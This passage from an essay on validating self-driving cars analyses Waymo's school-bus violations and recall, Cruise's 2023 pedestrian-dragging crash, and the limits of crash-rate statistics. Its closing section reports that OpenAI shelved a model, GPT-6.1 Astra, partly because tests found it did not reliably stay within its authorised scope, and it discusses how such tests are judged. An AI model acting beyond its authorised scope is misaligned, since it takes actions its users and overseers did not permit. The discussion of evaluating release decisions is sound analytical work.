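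The incident on 12 January had a different cause from the one in the recall. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

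The November update may therefore have fixed the defect it targeted and still have left cars breaking the law. The January failure came from the car and the assistant together. A simulation in which a scripted assistant always answers correctly would never reproduce it, so testers would have to include wrong answers from the assistant among the disturbances the search can choose.

In early December, the Austin school district had lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours, and School Transportation News quotes a district official as saying that "another two or three violations" followed. Waymo described the session as data collection, so it may not have been meant to prove that the update worked, and such a short session could hardly have done so. Waymo says that its cars meet thousands of school buses every week. If they meet 2,000 a week and commit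 a violation in one of every 2,000 encounters, there will be about one violation a week, but a session of 100 encounters would have a 95% chance of containing none.

In November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a completed recall was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

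Both statements can be true, and neither gives a rate of violations. Cars drove with the defect for about two months before the update, whereas the period after it could include most of a school year. Even if violations became half as frequent after the update, most of them could still have happened in that period. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate a rate. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing. Neither the recall query nor the Safety Board's investigation had reached a conclusion by mid-November 2026.

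Two later Waymo recalls suggest that choosing the wrong response is a recurring problem. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars could detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down for it but not stop. Waymo (2026) attributes problems at closed freeway construction zones partly to cars "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and partly to a failure to recognise the zones. Testing perception alone would miss cases where the car detected the hazard but responded badly.

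### A pull-over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), but she survived.

Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after many kinds of collision and to stay where they were after others, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over makes sense after a light knock on the side, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) and the accompanying documents, Cruise accepted that its software could make a car pull over when it ought to stay still, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front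 of the car. The recall covered 950 vehicles.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Before the impact, the car had correctly detected and tracked the pedestrian, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Exponent identified several errors after that:

- The car lost track of the woman. Most of her body was outside the view of its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. One camera still showed her lower legs, but the software did not track them.
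- It mistook a frontal impact for a side collision, as Carrier Management (2024) reports, and so chose to pull over when it could have stopped in place.
- It misjudged its own position and did not recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

Perception clearly failed here, but the specification seems to have had a gap as well. This is an inference from the published findings. The rule for choosing a manoeuvre might have worked if the car had classified the impact correctly. However, it allowed the car to move on the strength of that classification, even though a person it had been tracking a moment earlier had disappeared. A stricter requirement could be:

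$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{hitPerson} \wedge \neg\,\text{located}) \rightarrow (\text{stationary}\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{confirmedClear})\big)$$

If the car has hit a person and cannot locate them, it must stay still until someone confirms that the way is clear. This rule depends on *hitPerson* being correct. If the car misclassifies the person as another vehicle, the rule will again allow it to move. A cautious version would apply the rule to any impact after the car has lost track of someone nearby, but this would cause some unnecessary stops in traffic.

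Many adversarial searches would have missed this failure. A simulation that ends at the first collision never reaches the pull-over. A tool that discards unavoidable crashes would have discarded this one, because Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident. A functional test that checks only whether the car clears the traffic lane after a collision would count the manoeuvre as a success. Comparison with a reference driver could have caught the failure if the simulation had continued after the impact. IoT World Today's *Cruise under DOJ investigation following published report on self driving taxi accident* reports that, according to the published findings, an attentive human would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

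Cruise paid for the technical analysis and the accompanying legal report, and the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, as Smith (2024) points out. Koopman (2024) analysed the crash from these two reports and notes that the technical one is redacted. These accounts don't make clear whether Cruise had ever tested what its cars do when a person is underneath them.

### Mileage and crash rates

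Waymo had reportedly driven 170 million miles autonomously by the time of its freeway recall in June 2026 (Curry, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). That is short of the 275 million miles without a death in RAND's calculation. At the human rate RAND used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, there would be an average of 1.9 deaths over the distance Waymo had driven. Even if Waymo's record had no deaths, it would only show that its rate is below about 1.8 per 100 million miles.

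Less severe crashes are more common, so comparisons based on them need fewer miles. In a statement to CBS News for *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), Waymo claims a fivefold reduction in crashes with injuries compared with human drivers, and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. The statement gives only the ratios, which are hard to judge without the number of crashes behind them, because a large ratio can come from very few. Suppose human drivers would have injured pedestrians in 60 crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's cars did so in five. The ratio is 12, but because of chance the true ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to 37.

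Human drivers do not report every minor crash, while a driverless car records everything, so comparing their crash rates makes humans look safer than they are unless the analyst corrects for the underreporting. A taxi fleet that avoids snow and mostly drives in selected cities should be compared with people driving in the same places and weather, not with a national average.

Waymo also compares single crashes with a model of a human driver. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, and she had minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo as saying that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14. Waymo describes the model as peer-reviewed. But a careful driver might have slowed down before the child appeared. If the model starts the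 human driver at the same 17 miles per hour, the comparison leaves out that possibility, and with it one of the questions NHTSA is investigating, which is how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time.

Waymo has also answered questions about school buses with its overall crash figures, a practice Koopman criticises in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. A low crash rate is good evidence about crashes but very weak evidence about obedience to one law, because most violations do not end in a crash. Waymo reports no collisions in the school-bus incidents, so a crash comparison would not include them.

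Austin's police compared repeat violations instead. About 98% of the people who received a citation for passing a school bus in the first semester did not receive a second one, whereas Waymo had 24. This isn't quite fair to Waymo, since a fleet encounters many more buses than one driver does. Violations per encounter would be a better measure. But the comparison does reflect a real difference, because a citation can teach a driver not to repeat a mistake that a fleet running the same software will repeat until engineers change the software.

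Real driving includes situations that nobody thought to test, such as a remote assistant giving the wrong answer. It also shows roughly how often situations occur, which an adversarial campaign does not. But mileage is evidence about the software that drove those miles, so the tens of millions of miles that Waymo's cars had covered before August 2025 could not have revealed behaviour that first appeared in that month's release. A test that stages a stopped school bus a few hundred times can run the night before a release, without putting children at risk.

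### Decisions to release, restrict or withhold

On 30 October 2025, Waymo's field safety committee decided to release the school-bus update ahead of the normal schedule. The recall report says this followed "successful validation", but doesn't say how many encounters were tested, under what conditions, or what result would have counted as failure. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tests were weak or whether the later violations had causes that no test of the update would have covered.

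In the meantime, the school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off students, but Waymo declined. In 2026, the same committee restricted freeway driving because of trouble at construction zones, until engineers could find the causes. Waymo may have treated Austin differently because it believed it had already found and corrected the cause there, though this is a guess. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to stop operating when there is proof that its software is breaking road rules. A company could set the criterion before the update goes out, for example that a single confirmed violation after the completion date suspends driving during school-bus hours.

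Developers of language models face similar decisions. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for the following month, after internal tests of honesty and authorised scope. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that one reason was that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. To check the decision, outsiders would need the test scenarios, the number of runs, the judges' error rate and the failure rate OpenAI was prepared to accept. Without these, they cannot tell whether the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra, or whether OpenAI tested it harder or applied a stricter standard. The choice of scenarios could matter a great deal, because the UK AI Security Institute's out-of-scope tests and OpenAI's own had ranked two earlier models in opposite orders.

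Withholding a model needs less evidence than releasing one. A few valid violations are enough to show that a problem exists, while a release has to rely on tests that found nothing serious. But a mistaken decision to withhold is harder to discover. After Waymo's update went into service, cameras on school buses soon recorded further violations. If OpenAI's tests exaggerated the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, there will be no record of public use to reveal the error.
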